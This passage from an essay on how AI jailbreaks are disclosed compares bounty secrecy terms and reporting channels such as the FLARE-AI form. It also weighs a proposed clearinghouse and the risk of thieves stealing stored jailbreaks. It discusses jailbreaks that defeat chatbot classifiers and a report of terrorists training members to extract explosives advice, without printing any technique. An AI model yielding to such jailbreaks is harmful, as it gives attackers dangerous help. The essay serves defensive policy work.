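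| Arrangement | May the finder publish? | May the finder tell other affected developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional software disclosure | Yes, after an embargo of a few months | Yes, privately, during the embargo |
| Anthropic's biology programme | Only with Anthropic's consent | Not clearly |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Only with OpenAI's consent | Not clearly |
| Anthropic's cyber channel | Yes, once the timing is agreed | Yes |
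| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal | Yes, in general terms, after a repair or a deadline | Yes |

There are good reasons for some secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that chatbots will help them design explosives and plan attacks. A biological jailbreak posted online could reach such people before any company had blocked it. Even after a company blocks it, a reworded version might work, or the original might work on another company's model. Jailbreaks are also written in ordinary language, so a clear description of one can reveal most of the method.

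These reasons support hiding the method from the public, but the agreements restrict more than public disclosure. A researcher who discovers that one jailbreak defeats both Claude and ChatGPT, and reports it to Anthropic's programme first, isn't clearly free to warn OpenAI or a government. If the researcher stays silent, OpenAI's users remain exposed to a flaw that OpenAI could have fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the terms protect the companies' reputations more than public safety. Their case is very strong here, because a private warning to another developer barely helps attackers.

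Katie Moussouris, who helped to establish coordinated disclosure in software, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when they might not be paid. In return for signing, testers in the biology programmes get a chance of a large reward, and Anthropic gives them its test questions and free use of a model. It can fairly ask them to protect the questions. The jailbreak is different, because the free copy has the same model and classifiers as the public product, so any flaw in it probably affects paying customers.

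Strict terms may also deter some testers from reporting flaws to the companies. When OpenAI launched a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News objected that the agreement would silence participants and leave them no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One wrote that the subject interested them but that signing was "a lot to ask". A few forum comments can't show how many good testers stay away, but a tester who refuses to sign may post the jailbreak on X or tell nobody.

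Anthropic's unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that the company can work with looser terms. Researchers can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they are explicitly free to report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the channel after the government's order against Fable 5. Another, better reason may be that defenders can often repair the software targeted by a leaked cyberattack method, while nobody can withdraw leaked instructions for making a pathogen. That would justify keeping biological prompts and answers secret for longer, but not from another developer whose model gives the same answers.

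### Reporting from outside

Many researchers never join a bounty, and some don't know where else to report a flaw. When Longpre and colleagues were designing the reporting tool FLARE-AI, they found that many people who study AI flaws were unaware of the existing channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Companies often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Of the 12 reporting systems the group compared, only three let reporters stay anonymous. The other nine could deter anyone who fears losing an account.

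Researchers who report a flaw to the right address may still not get an answer. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI at the address that the company's bounty page gives for problems with its models, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings, but most researchers have no such contacts.

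They also write that a researcher outside the bounties has no safe way to send a developer a jailbreak concerning biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. This may be too strong. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a form for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats, and it did not mention having to join a programme. If the form was still open when they wrote in August, an outsider could have used it to report a biological jailbreak, but not a chemical one.

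*Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, posted in May 2026, documents a researcher's correspondence with Anthropic about a reported flaw. Its subtitle is "94 Days of Non-Response", but the record includes two replies from the company. Nobody has independently confirmed the account, and it doesn't establish whether the flaw was serious. Still, two replies in three months would be too few for a researcher waiting to decide whether to publish.

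A complaint in December 2026 concerned one of the jailbreaks from CERT's 2025 notice. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher had reported two techniques that worked on Claude, and Anthropic had marked both as resolved. Shortly before the company's stock market listing, the researcher tried one of them again and found that the same prompts still worked. The researcher also said that Anthropic had not answered further reports. This is one person's claim, reported second-hand by a Greek technology news outlet, and should be treated with caution.

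If the claim is right, Anthropic may never have fixed the flaw properly, or it may have fixed one model and released a later one with the same weakness. Google's bounty staff had seen flaws disappear and return with further training. A company could catch returning flaws by rerunning old jailbreaks on every new model, and when it calls a flaw "resolved", it should always state the version tested and the date. CERT received the original reports, so it would be well placed to rerun the prompts and say who was right.

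These cases can't show how often companies ignore reports, because researchers who get a quick, helpful answer have little reason to write about it. They also don't show why a company stayed silent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits plays a part. They point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, and later retreated from that position. This shows that OpenAI cares about liability, as any large company would, but it isn't evidence that anyone left a report unanswered for that reason.

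### Narrower agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to make several changes now, starting with a narrower secrecy agreement. It would still cover the full prompts and the harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period ends. They could also report the flaw to governments and to any other developer whose models share it.

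The agreement would need to define "general terms", or companies and researchers would argue over what each disclosure could include. A sensible minimum would be the model and version, the type of harm, the share of test questions on which the jailbreak worked, and the dates it was reported and fixed. Customers and regulators could judge a company's response from those facts, and an attacker would learn very little. The CERT Coordination Center went further in 2025 by outlining how each technique worked. That was defensible for low-severity jailbreaks but would be unwise for one that helped with biological weapons.

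The second change, published grading rules with a right of appeal, matters for disclosure as well as payment. If a company alone decides which flaws are serious, it can call a flaw minor, and others then have little reason to ask about it. The published rules should leave out the marking scheme for individual biology questions, because a list of what a complete answer contains would help an attacker.

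Barton-Cooper and Gleave also call for channels that stay open all year and cover more kinds of harm, and for companies to share jailbreaks and defences routinely. The Frontier Model Forum has already arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish how much the members use it. Of the seven companies CERT notified in 2025, only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are current members of the Forum, so the agreement alone would not have reached DeepSeek, Mistral and X.

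### One report for many recipients

Security channels often reject reports of bias, dangerous advice or other failures that don't involve a break-in. In 2024 Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, which extends the software disclosure procedure to these problems. FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released in July 2026, is a tool for making such disclosures. It accepts reports of any kind of AI flaw, whether or not the flaw has hurt anyone.

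The researcher with the Brindlemoor testimonials would start with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the reporter answers yes to the third question, the normal process stops and the form directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions come next. The reporter then identifies the affected systems and describes the flaw and its likely harm. Developers had told the designers that they need to know the model's version, where the reporter was, and whether the reporter used the company's website, its programming interface or somebody else's product. On most existing forms, reporters give only the model's name.

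FLARE-AI's form has six compulsory fields, and a thorough report can fill up to 30. Filling in Anthropic's, Google's and CERT's forms and OpenAI's security form separately would mean completing at least 30 compulsory fields. FLARE-AI also suggests which company policies the flaw might violate and who should receive the report.

The reporter can download the finished report and send it personally, or have FLARE-AI send it to recipients chosen from dozens of developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators. The recipients' software can read and sort the reports automatically. A reporter with a working jailbreak should send the method to the affected companies and CERT first, because some of the databases exist to inform the public.

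FLARE-AI's designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT. In some sessions, security researchers used early versions of the form to refile real flaws they had found before. They had trouble with ambiguous terms and questions with no "unknown" option, which the designers then fixed. The sessions were a good way to improve the form, but the researchers were experienced and already understood the flaws they were reporting. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster sorting or quicker repairs.

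FLARE-AI can send a report to a company's official address, but nobody there has to read it, so reports may still go unanswered. Easier reporting could also add to the flood of worthless AI-written submissions. If 1,000 bad reports each went to ten organisations, their staff would have 10,000 copies to sort through between them. The standard format would help them spot duplicates, but someone would still have to test the plausible reports.

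### A clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think an independent clearinghouse should eventually do that work once for everybody. Researchers whose identities it had checked would send it their jailbreaks at any time of year. Its staff would grade each one by a common standard, and outside specialists would judge whether the model's answers were really dangerous. The staff would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time and set a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, they would pay the finder a bounty, help with publication, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took.

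The coffee researcher would then file one report and get one grade, instead of three of each, and all three companies would hear of the flaw on the same day. The identity checks would exclude people who report only anonymously. They make sense for flaws involving biological weapons but seem unnecessary for those involving fake testimonials.

The term "relevant government bodies" also needs a tighter definition. The services in CERT's notice came from the United States, France and China, and any government that learns of an unrepaired jailbreak could exploit it. Companies might also resist early warnings if they expected them to lead to a sudden order like the one against Fable 5. Sending warnings only about dangerous flaws, and only to bodies that test models, would reduce both problems.

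A clearinghouse could not force a company to repair a flaw unless a law gave it that power. Its main leverage would be publication, but CERT's experience in 2025 shows that this can be weak when companies' entries just read "unknown". Publishing each model's repair times every few months would probably embarrass a slow company more than a single notice does.

### Who would pay?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that participating developers fund the bounties, but they don't say who would pay the clearinghouse's staff. The bounties look affordable. If a jailbreak that worked on eight companies' models earned $35,000, the top reward in Anthropic's biology programme, each company would pay $4,375, or $8,750 if only four contributed. The other four would still get the warning for free, because withholding it would endanger their users, so each company would be tempted to let its rivals pay.

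Funding the staff is harder, because a grader who depends on the companies' money may hesitate to call their flaws critical. There is a precedent for government funding, since CISA sponsored CERT's notice, but foreign developers might distrust an organisation funded by the US government, and a government can cut the organisation's budget. It may work best to pay the staff with public money and the bounties with company money. The companies' contributions should be fixed for several years and based on their size, so that no company can save money by getting a flaw graded lower or by threatening to leave after a harsh grade.

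### Would a store of flaws be a target?

A clearinghouse would hold working attacks on many companies' models, including some models not yet repaired, so criminals and foreign intelligence services would have good reason to break in. Longpre and colleagues warn of this danger, and they designed FLARE-AI to keep no central copy of the reports, so a thief who broke in should find no archive to steal. A clearinghouse couldn't work that way, because its staff would need the prompts to test them and check the repairs.

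Stores of this kind already exist. 0DIN had 11 working bypasses for a Claude model on the day it came out, and HackerOne handles reports for Anthropic's biology programme. A clearinghouse would give thieves another target, and a more valuable one if it became the main place to report flaws. Stolen jailbreaks may also stay useful for longer than stolen software flaws, which lose much of their value once customers have installed the patches. A thief can reword an old jailbreak or use it on downloaded models that nobody can update.

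The best protection would be to keep as little as possible. The staff could pass the prompts to the affected companies, delete the harmful answers as soon as specialists had graded them, and keep only the dates, grades and success rates needed for the statistics. This conflicts with another part of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan, in which the clearinghouse would host shared collections of jailbreaks for training classifiers. Such a collection would help smaller developers most, because they have few examples of their own, but it would also be the most useful thing for a thief to steal from the clearinghouse. If each developer kept its own copy instead, a thief could steal the collection from whichever developer had the worst security.
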